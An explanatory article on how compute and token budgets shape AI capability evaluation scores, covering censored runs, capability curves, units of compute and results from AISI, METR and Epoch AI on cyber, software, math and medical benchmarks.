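# Reporting AI capability evaluations across several compute budgets

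## What a compute budget is and how it limits a test score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as bugs to fix or mathematics problems to solve, counts the successes and reports a score. Current models can work on a single task for seconds or for days, so someone has to decide when to stop them, and that decision affects the score. A model's *budget* is the most computation it may use on one attempt. An evaluator who tests the same model at several budgets can draw a *capability curve*, which plots measured performance against the compute allowed.

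The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the source of much of the evidence on this subject, is a research organisation inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its purpose is to help governments understand AI risks and act on them to keep the public safe. It tests leading models before and after release. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, it focuses on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

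### One repair that runs out of tokens

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, used a family of bug-fixing tasks in its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent receives a small, buggy software library and a script of failing tests. It may run the script to check its fixes, and the same script later determines the score. People needed just under two hours on average.

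In an invented example, a model attempts such a task with a budget of one million tokens. A *token* is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Every token takes some computation, so evaluators usually measure a model's work by counting tokens. The computation used during the run is *inference compute*, which many papers call test-time compute. The developer used the *training compute* to make the model, and the test doesn't change that amount.

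A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the *scaffold* or harness, turns it into an agent. METR's scaffold was a simple loop that sent the model the task and a transcript of everything so far, took the next action from its reply, executed that action, added the result to the transcript, and prompted the model again. Each pass through the loop is a turn. The whole attempt is a *run*, also called a trajectory in papers.

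The agent lists the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and traces the fault to one function. The transcript grows with each turn, and the model has to reread it every time. Token budgets often include this rereading. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts input, output and reasoning tokens together. If the transcript averages 40,000 tokens, 25 turns use up the million-token budget, even if the model has written only a page or two of code. The agent saves its repair on turn 25, but the repair contains a misspelt variable name that it would have found by running the tests on turn 26. The scaffold stops the run before then, the tests fail, and the score is zero.

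That zero correctly records the result within one million tokens, but it is very weak evidence of whether the model can repair the library.

The compute budget is one part of an evaluation's *protocol*, the full set of rules, which also covers the tools, the feedback, the number of answers the agent may submit and the conditions for stopping. These other rules can matter as much as the token count. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a model scored 213 points on the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the gold-medal line, with 10,000. Long runs also need a way around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. One way is *context compaction*, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. *Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator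 puts into such things to get a model to show the most it can do. METR's annotators reviewed 152 failed runs by GPT-4o and judged that 51% of the decisive mistakes looked easy to fix by general improvements to the agent.

An evaluator with ten million tokens can also divide them in different ways. One run of ten million is *serial* compute; ten independent runs of one million each is *parallel* compute. The usual measure for the parallel case is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines it for a whole test as the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

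pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67%. Somebody still has to recognise which of the five answers is the right one.

### Why the score is a lower bound

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, mentions affordability and comparability as reasons for capping runs. Runs in AISI's cyber tests cost only about $10 each on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one public leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

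A run that ends at its cap without a solution is a *censored run*. The term comes from statistics, where a patient still alive at the end of a medical trial has a censored survival time because researchers know only that it exceeds the length of the trial. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) uses the term this way for runs cut off at one million tokens.

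McFadyen and colleagues build a capability curve from κ, the number of tokens at which a run first reaches a correct solution, with κ infinite if it never would. Under a cap of B tokens, the evaluator records a success exactly when κ ≤ B, and the score S(B) is the share of runs that succeed. Raising the cap to B′ can add successes but cannot remove any, so S(B) ≤ S(B′). If the curve is still rising at B, there is good reason to expect S(B′) to be strictly higher, which is why AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score on a rising curve as a lower bound and not as the model's ceiling.

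The inequality assumes a protocol in which a correct answer counts whenever it comes. If only the final answer counts, more tokens can lower the score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a correct answer and then abandon it. The inequality also assumes that the first million tokens of a long run look like a run capped at one million. METR (2026), in a survey of capability metrics, points out that this fails if the agent knows its budget, just as a person would plan a day's work differently from a week's. METR adds that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. Finally, the inequality applies to the true success rate, S(B), which an estimate from five runs per task can exceed by chance.

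Not every failure comes from the cap. McFadyen and colleagues recorded why each run ended. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 34% of runs without feedback exhausted their budget. On HealthBench none did; every run ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. Among METR's 152 failed GPT-4o runs, 18 failed because the agent submitted too early, far short of its limit. A larger budget alone would not have helped those runs. A run cut off by the cap was also not necessarily close to success. METR fixed one kind of mistake by hand in ten failed runs and let them continue. Four succeeded, and three of the other six got stuck in loops until the tokens ran out.

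A fixed token cap seriously distorts scores, rather than just adding noise, because it mainly affects long tasks. AISI finds in cyber and software tests that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would need, so the cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains from using more tokens on the same task. An agent that uses twice the tokens on a task that would take a person twice as long is just doing a bigger task, at the same fraction of the human cost. A curve of score against compute, averaged over many tasks, mixes the two effects.

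### Three shapes

The curves below are invented. The letters stand for four models, the height is the share of tasks solved, and each step to the right multiplies the tokens allowed per run by ten.

```
     flat                  rising                crossing
80% |                     |                B    |                D
70% |                     |                     |
60% |                     |           B         |           D
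50% |                     |                     |           C    C
40% |      A    A    A    |      B              |      C
30% | A                   |                     | C    D
20% |                     | B                   |
10% |                     |                     | D
    +---------------------+---------------------+---------------------
     0.1M  1M   10M  100M  0.1M  1M   10M  100M  0.1M  1M   10M  100M
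```

An evaluator who tests only at one million tokens reports 40% for both A and B. A's score is sound because its curve has reached a *plateau*, where more compute adds little or nothing, but B's score would double by 100 million tokens. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the single score, and often the rest of the report doesn't help. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources and found that 42 stated no token budget.

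B's straight line is also easy to misread, because the token axis is logarithmic. The first 20-point gain takes 0.9 million extra tokens per run, and the last takes 90 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about similar published results, where a line that looks like steady progress means that the compute needed for each further percentage point grows roughly exponentially.

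A's plateau describes the model under one protocol. In a real example, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to ten million added about 0.3 points. But when the same researchers split the full budget into ten shorter runs and counted the best one, average performance was 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a single long run. Part of that gain comes from selecting the best answer. Still, the plateau shows only that a longer run does not help, since more compute can help when it is spread across several runs.

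A single score for C and D hides the fact that their ranking reverses as the budget grows. C leads by 40% to 30% at one million tokens and trails by 50% to 60% at ten million, so league tables made at the two budgets would both be correct but rank the models in opposite orders. McFadyen and colleagues found similar crossings in real results when they compared one long run with ten short ones that had the same total budget. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the long run was ahead until somewhere between nine and ten million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, the short runs took the lead at about 219,000 tokens. METR depicts a similar crossing between agents and people on most present-day tasks, with agents ahead at low spending and people ahead at high spending.

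### How the cap came to matter

Agents' scores used to stay roughly flat as their compute budget grew. METR's GPT-4o report found that agents often completed a task for a tenth of what a person would cost, but were "weaker at turning a larger budget into better performance". Extra compute did help early systems when a program could generate many candidate answers and check them easily. AlphaCode, a programming system cited in METR's survey of metrics, went from close to 0% on a single try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

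The next development was reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and reported that its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose smoothly with both training compute and the compute used for reasoning on each problem. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that, on certain benchmarks, a non-reasoning model of similar scale would have needed ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model.

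Agents built on later models keep working for much longer. AISI dates the change in its cyber tests to November 2025, after which new models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. It also cites a software-rebuilding test on which a model used up to a billion tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving, but each additional token eventually helped less, until an agent's long run scaled no better than independent fresh attempts.

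### Three questions behind one number

Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. Part of the problem is that people use one number to answer three questions, each of which requires a different part of the curve of score against compute.

What a model can do on a small compute budget matters for everyday use and, if the skill is dangerous, for what a person with little money could do with it. The evaluator can read the score from the curve at a small budget or, as METR does, find the smallest budget that reaches a given score. In the invented example, A and C score highest at 100,000 tokens, with 30% each.

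An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do with large resources needs its score at the plateau, since the concern is a company or a state that can pay for long runs. By this measure, B and D are far ahead. METR notes that the plateau score is undefined if the curve never flattens. The score at the largest budget tested is then a lower bound. Testing with too small a budget can underestimate a model by enough to change a safety decision. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at two million tokens that might reach 30% at fifty million. The answer also goes out of date, because as the price per token falls, ordinary users can afford capabilities that used to be expensive.

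Comparing two models at equal cost requires both curves, measured over the same range and under the same protocol. C is better below the point where the curves cross and D is better above it, which no single number can express. Equal numbers of tokens cost the same only if both models have the same price per token. A low cap can be sensible when comparing models. AISI has estimated *time horizons* for cyber tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because without one the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. The cap preserved the differences between models but understated what each could do.

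METR considers a raw score fine when spending beyond some reasonable amount hardly changes performance. An evaluator can check this only by testing at more than one budget.

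## How much measured capability changes with the budget

A larger budget can leave a model's score unchanged or raise it by more than ten percentage points, depending on the test. The broadest evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, who ran the same models on very different kinds of task under one protocol.

### One protocol for many kinds of task

The researchers chose three successive models from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers ran every model on five benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. In SWE-Bench Pro, the model has to change real software, and a set of tests checks the changes.

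Each model ran ten times on each task. In five runs, the scaffold reported after every answer whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Across all models and 398 tasks, that makes nearly 24,000 runs, each capped at 5 to 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark. The scaffold was a simple loop with context compaction, and the models could keep submitting new answers. The team avoided more sophisticated methods, so a better scaffold might improve the same models' results.

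The researchers also reused results that AISI had collected on two cybersecurity tests, which followed similar rules but covered a partly different set of models. One is a suite of 71 self-contained tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the other is a single long exercise with a cap of 100 million.

The researchers measured the gain from a larger budget against the budgets typical of published results. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench have published token limits. TerminalBench limits each task by time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns, from 50 to 250. For these two, the researchers checked how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached the published limit. This gave a range of token budgets for each benchmark, and they measured the gain from the top of that range.

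| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9M to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5M to 16M | 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The paper doesn't define the figure after the ± sign. Each gain is an average over the six models, so the figure presumably measures how much the models differed, which was a lot in the top two rows. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

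The FrontierMath result is also based on only twelve problems. The gain of 11.7 points corresponds to 84 extra successes in 720 runs, but all of those runs were attempts at the same twelve. The problems are public, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is based on 100 questions, but it is probably a little too high. The published limit of 64,000 tokens covers only the tokens a model writes, and the study treats it as a limit on all tokens, so the study's starting budget is slightly smaller than the real one.

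### Two different answers for the same software tests

AISI's July 2026 summary of this work reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. That is much larger than the gains in the table above, which are 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

Most of the difference comes from where the comparison starts. One million tokens is near the bottom of the typical range for both benchmarks, while the paper starts from the top of that range, at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. At those budgets the models had already made most of their gains, so the paper's comparison leaves those gains out.

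The 25% is also probably a relative increase, although AISI doesn't specify. AISI gives a corresponding figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions. McFadyen and colleagues found average gains below 12 points on both benchmarks of that kind, which would fit a relative rise of 22% but not a rise of 22 points. The six models ended at about 66% on the two software benchmarks, so a relative increase of 25% would mean a rise of roughly 13 points, from about 53%.

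The more useful starting point depends on how the published score was produced. TerminalBench's median time limit is 15 minutes, and only its slowest tasks get close to 3.3 hours, so 7.3 million tokens is a generous estimate of what most tasks receive. The paper that introduced SWE-Bench Pro allowed 50 turns and two dollars per run. A larger budget could add a good deal to a score from a setup like that. Doubling a budget of 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro would probably add almost nothing, at least with this kind of scaffold.

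### Cyber tasks

Cybersecurity tasks went on rewarding extra compute well beyond ten million tokens. In the March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, each organisation ran part of its private test suite on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

S(B) ≈ a + b · log₂ B

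Here b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. A test with the lower cap would have counted them as tasks the models could not solve. In the 71-task suite, 8% would be about six tasks, so the figure depends on only a few results. AISI also acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The data that McFadyen and colleagues reused support the same conclusion with more models, since all ten were still improving on the 71 tasks at the 50-million-token cap.

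Longer exercises show a stronger effect. Folkerts and colleagues, at AISI and Irregular, tested models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, with budgets between 10 million and 100 million tokens per run. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them, so these results are weak evidence of how the agents would perform against well-defended targets.

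AISI expects performance on the ranges to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. But in the data that McFadyen and colleagues reused, the average number of completed steps was still rising at the cap for only three of the five models. It had levelled off at a low score for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at a high score, short of the maximum, for Mythos Preview. The range is a single task, so these results can't show how common such patterns are.

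### Programs that take people weeks

AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens to do work that takes a person a week. Few benchmarks allow close to that many, but *MirrorCode* does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built it with METR.

In each task the model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read its documentation and study some example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of these from the model. The benchmark covers 25 programs. In the original study most attempts had a budget of one billion tokens, and the current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days.

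Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI help 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per run. A $10 cap would have stopped this run at 4% of its eventual spending, with a score of zero. Another attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The rebuilt gotree still failed one of its 2,001 tests, so it doesn't count as solved under the benchmark's strict rule. That rule may explain why two accounts of the results disagree. *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, a news report in The Decoder, gives Opus 4.7 the highest solve rate, 56%, and adds that no model solved any of the largest tasks. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's creators as writing that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of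 code. Both accounts can be true if the creators call a nearly perfect version a success, as they do with gotree, or if they don't class pkl as large. Clark also quotes them as finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run.

These results reflect better models as well as spending. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Opus 4.7 cost a third as much to run as the older Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, though GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5. The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that models rebuilt some that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. This suggests that memorisation was not the main factor, though it may have helped.

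### Time horizons and the speed of progress

The choice of budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI tracks progress in cybersecurity with time horizons. A model's horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rates crosses 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, which AISI doesn't name, the horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

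The 14-hour figure is much less certain than it looks, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, AISI had kept the 2.5-million cap because it could not calculate horizons without it. The July estimate uses a penalised logistic fit, which keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there are few failures to learn from, but the part of the curve beyond 12 hours is still an extrapolation. The lower figure is also uncertain, since Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even at 2.5 million tokens. The data support the conclusion that the low cap substantially shortens the estimated horizon, but not a precise estimate of how much.

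Because newer models gained more from the larger budget, the trend over time changed as well. For models released over the year before July 2026, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every d months, it follows

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

and a trend that is 60% steeper on a logarithmic scale has a doubling time of d/1.6. AISI's earlier estimate at 2.5 million tokens was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Applied to that figure, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about seventeenfold instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, since the two estimates cover different periods, but it shows how much a forecaster could get wrong by overlooking the cap. By comparison, leaving any single model out of AISI's earlier estimate moved the doubling time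 only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI's general conclusion is that newer models benefit more from extra compute, but the results of McFadyen and colleagues support this only on some tests. They measured how steeply each model's score rose with the budget once it had begun to succeed, and compared this with the model's release date. On a scale where 1 means that a newer model always has the steeper curve and 0 means no relationship, the cyber tasks scored 0.94, and FrontierMath and TerminalBench scored 0.60. SWE-Bench Pro scored only 0.20, and Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench were close to zero. A low budget cap therefore makes recent progress in cybersecurity look slower than it is, but it would be wrong to adjust results on medical questions for the same effect.

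All the models in that comparison date from April 2026 or earlier. If the pattern in cybersecurity has continued, evaluations with the same low cap underestimate later models' capabilities even more.

### Where a larger budget added little

METR has found much weaker effects on software tasks. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which mainly compares scaffolds, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with eight million tokens per run. Scores had not clearly leveled off at that budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed. METR calls this result preliminary and gives no figure for it, and it covers only one model in one scaffold.

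The result is consistent with AISI's software figures, because the large gain that AISI reports lies between one and ten million tokens, and METR started at eight million. Beyond that point, McFadyen and colleagues also found very little further gain on SWE-Bench Pro. On present evidence, gains on software tasks of this size seem to stop at around ten million tokens, while gains on AISI's cyber tasks continue.

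The rules for ending a run may also have played a part. In the AISI study, the scaffold invited models to reconsider and submit again. METR's agents decided when they were finished, and a higher cap doesn't help an agent that submits early. METR thinks that prompting them not to give up early might improve their results.

A similar problem affects other benchmarks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the METR researcher joelbkr cites PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. He infers that the agents could have done better with more work. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because agents may also work longer when an attempt is going well.

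His main example is RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended problems in machine learning research. METR's staff considered the problems far too hard for the models of 2024 and expected scores to level off quickly. The curve of best score against number of separate attempts seemed to bend slightly between 12 and 20 attempts per problem, but the bend disappeared when they collected more data. According to a note to the article, however, the score from a single attempt does usually level off as the attempt gets longer.

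RE-Bench therefore supports both sides, depending on how the evaluator uses the compute. An agent can see its score on these problems while it works, so a scaffold could make repeated fresh attempts and keep the best result. *When Agents Slow Down* found the same weakness in long runs and compared the agents with past programming contestants. The contestants kept improving at an increasing rate, while the agents' improvement slowed.

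### Does self-checking explain the differences?

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. Checking lets an agent detect a failed attempt and try something else; without it, the agent may refine a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

Several results fit the idea that a larger budget helps more when the model can check its work. In MirrorCode, models can run the visible tests at any time without ending the run, and they made use of very large budgets. In cyber tasks, a model can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. In HealthBench, models write medical advice with no tools for checking it, and scores hardly changed with the budget.

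Humanity's Last Exam fits this explanation less well. The models had no tools there either, yet they gained 8.3 ± 7.5 points from the larger budget even without feedback. When the scaffold told them whether each answer was right, they gained 15.5 ± 12.3 points. This comparison is the closest to a direct test of the explanation, because it changes the feedback and keeps the models and questions the same. It suggests that models can benefit from extra compute without a reliable check, but benefit more with one. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference to the gain, which was 11.9 points with it and 11.4 without. Models could run calculations there, so they may already have been able to judge fairly well whether an answer was right.

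HealthBench gives more reason to doubt that a lack of feedback is the main reason for the flat curve. In half of the runs, the scaffold gave the model its answer's exact score, and the larger budget still added only about half a point. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons: the models may lack the medical knowledge, the AI grader may have failed to reward better answers, or the scaffold may have suited the task badly.

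Being able to check work is not enough either. Agents working on SWE-Bench Pro can run their code, yet doubling a budget of 16 million tokens barely improved their results. An agent that learns from a check that it has failed still needs another approach it can carry out. McFadyen and colleagues therefore prefer a broader explanation, in which compute helps when a task gives the model some productive way to use it, such as searching, revising or testing. This explanation fits all of the results, but it is hard to use for prediction because evaluators often have to try a larger budget to find out whether a task offers productive work.

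Task length may also explain why some tasks gain more from a larger budget. The exercises where the largest budgets helped most, MirrorCode and the cyber ranges, are easy to check but also very long, and a long task needs many tokens whether or not the agent checks anything. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are short, so length doesn't explain the gains there. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could run the same long tasks at several budgets with and without the tools for testing a solution. If the gains come from checking, scores should rise less with budget when the agent doesn't have those tools.

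## Choosing the unit of compute and the range of budgets

Before testing a model at several budgets, an evaluator has to choose a unit of compute and the range of budgets to cover. Both choices depend on how the result will be used.

A company that wants an agent to fix routine bugs cares what each repair costs and how long its staff will wait for it, so money and elapsed time are the natural units. Budgets above what the company would pay are of little interest. An institute that tracks progress from one model to the next needs a steadier unit than money, because prices change. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that such studies compare models at matched budgets within a large shared range. Telling two generations apart can take much less compute. Jorgensen and colleagues distinguished successive generations using 20 runs of at most one million tokens each, less than a thousandth of the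 tokens that their full evaluation allowed. They also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model can solve, so an evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve can't rely on small runs and needs the largest budget available.

### Five ways to count

| Unit | What it counts | What distorts it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes | Rereading of the transcript; different tokenizers | Trends; comparing budgets under one scaffold |
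| Output tokens | What the model writes, including its reasoning | Leaves out reading; different tokenizers | Short questions without tools; how efficiently a model works |
| Turns | Passes through the scaffold's loop | Turns vary greatly in length | Matching older results that had a turn limit |
| Money | The bill for the run | Price changes; discounts for cached input | Product decisions; comparisons with people |
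| Elapsed time | Hours from start to stop | Hardware speed; waiting for tools | Work with a deadline |

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, so the same file might be 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another. A cap of one million tokens would then let the second model read less text. A token also takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. Token counts are therefore more reliable for comparing budgets for one model than for comparing different models.

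Total tokens and output tokens drift apart as a run gets longer, because the model rereads the transcript on every turn. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the transcript, then *n* turns use

T(n) = a · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. A run of 19 turns that each add about 5,300 tokens comes to one million, and 900,000 of those are rereading.

Rereading is cheap if the provider caches the earlier text, which means storing the results of processing it. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference*, a glossary entry on running AI agents, explains that later requests often repeat much of the earlier conversation, so caching affects both speed and cost. Suppose that new input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input $0.30 and output $15, and that the model wrote 20,000 of the 100,000 new tokens in the 19-turn run. These prices are invented, but the gap is realistic. The token count is one million either way,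 but the run costs $0.81 with caching and $3.24 without it.

Output tokens leave out the rereading, so they are a better measure of how much work a model does. McFadyen and colleagues set their budgets in total tokens but switched to output tokens to study efficiency. On four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. However, output tokens are a poor limit on an agent because it could read files indefinitely without using them up.

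Turns are easy to count but hard to compare, because one turn may be a single short command and the next a long stretch of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. A turn limit also favours an agent that packs several commands into each turn.

METR's (2026) survey of capability metrics points out that measuring compute in money allows comparison with human labour. METR adds that the total should ideally include every cost, such as running an experiment, and not only the model's tokens. However, $10 buys more tokens each time prices fall, so a trend at a constant dollar budget reflects both better models and cheaper computation. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while performance at the frontier still requires higher spending. An evaluator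 who records new input, cached input and output tokens separately can recalculate the cost whenever prices change.

Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider is. It also includes time when the model is idle while a tool runs. An agent that delegates work to several subagents in parallel can use many times more tokens in an hour than one that doesn't delegate. McFadyen and colleagues limited each model call to 90 minutes and repeated the runs that hit that limit, so that a slow response would not count as a failure.

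### Converting turns to tokens

Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 19 stated a token limit, 14 a time limit, four a turn limit and four a cost limit. They had to convert between units to compare these limits with their own budgets.

To estimate the tokens used at SWE-Bench Pro's limits of 50 to 250 turns, the study took the total tokens each of its own runs had used on reaching the limit, averaged them for each model, and then took the median of the six models' averages. For example, if the averages at 50 turns were 300,000, 380,000, 450,000, 496,000, 600,000 and 900,000 tokens (invented figures), the median would be halfway between the third and fourth, at 473,000, which is the study's actual result for 50 turns. Taking the median prevents one model that reads enormous files from dominating the estimate.

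Raising the limit from 50 to 250 turns increased token use by a factor of 34, to 16 million tokens. The formula above predicts a factor of about 25, so rereading can explain most of the increase. The average rose from about 9,500 to 64,000 tokens per turn, so an evaluator can't convert turns to tokens at a fixed rate.

The conversion also depends on the scaffold, which in this study compacted the transcript once it exceeded 130,000 tokens. A scaffold that compacted it sooner would use fewer tokens for the same number of turns. The paper doesn't explain how it counted runs that ended before the limit, which could matter a good deal at 250 turns.

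### Why budgets rise by factors

In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds five points, going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds five, but going from 75 to 100 million adds only about two. Four tests at 25, 50, 75 and 100 million tokens cover just two doublings, while four at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 million cover about ten.

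There is also a theoretical reason, at least for parallel compute. *When Agents Slow Down* compares an agent's solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, the chess ranking system in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. If one of two equally skilled agents makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, the odds are ten to one that it produces the best solution. Spending a tenfold larger budget on independent attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points, whatever the starting budget. On average across the benchmarks, all four agent systems in the study gained less than this at the largest budgets, so the gains from small budget increases there would be hard to distinguish from chance.

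If an evaluator makes separate runs at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, the three smaller budgets add at most 11% to the tokens used at the largest. The smaller runs show what someone with few resources could do, and the budget at which a model begins to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues defined that point as the lowest budget with a success rate above 5%. On every benchmark, newer models tended to reach it at smaller budgets, though the correlations were modest. A test that started at 10 million tokens could miss this change.

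The largest budget tested has to increase over time. MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off in every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew from one period to the next. The March 2026 study stopped at 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks. In July, AISI reported that the latest models scored even higher on those tasks with more than 100 million.

An evaluator who raises the top budget should still report results at the old ones. Epoch AI raised its limit on FrontierMath from 100,000 to one million tokens during 2025. Anyone who draws a trend line across that change credits the later models with gains that came partly from the larger budget. Testing the later models at 100,000 tokens as well would show how much the larger budget contributed.

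### How many tokens a longer task needs

The largest budget should be enough for the longest task in the test. AISI offers some help with estimating this. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one, and compared this with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly a power law:

C = c · h^β

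Here C is the fewest tokens, h is the human time, c is a constant and β is the exponent. AISI reports a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If this exponent is β, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

AISI illustrates the finding with round figures: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than the exponent implies. From a one-minute task to a one-hour task, an exponent of 1.0 would multiply the tokens by 60, and 0.7 would multiply them by about 18. An increase from one thousand to one million tokens would require an exponent of about 1.7.

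One possible explanation is that AISI fitted human time as a power of tokens. An exponent of 0.7 on tokens is the same as an exponent of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, on human time. The table starts from an assumed 3,000 tokens for a one-minute task.

| | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's illustration | thousands | millions | billions |
| Exponent 0.7 on human time | 3,000 | 53,000 | 700,000 |
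| Exponent 1.0 on either | 3,000 | 180,000 | 7.2 million |
| Exponent 0.7 on tokens | 3,000 | 1.0 million | 200 million |

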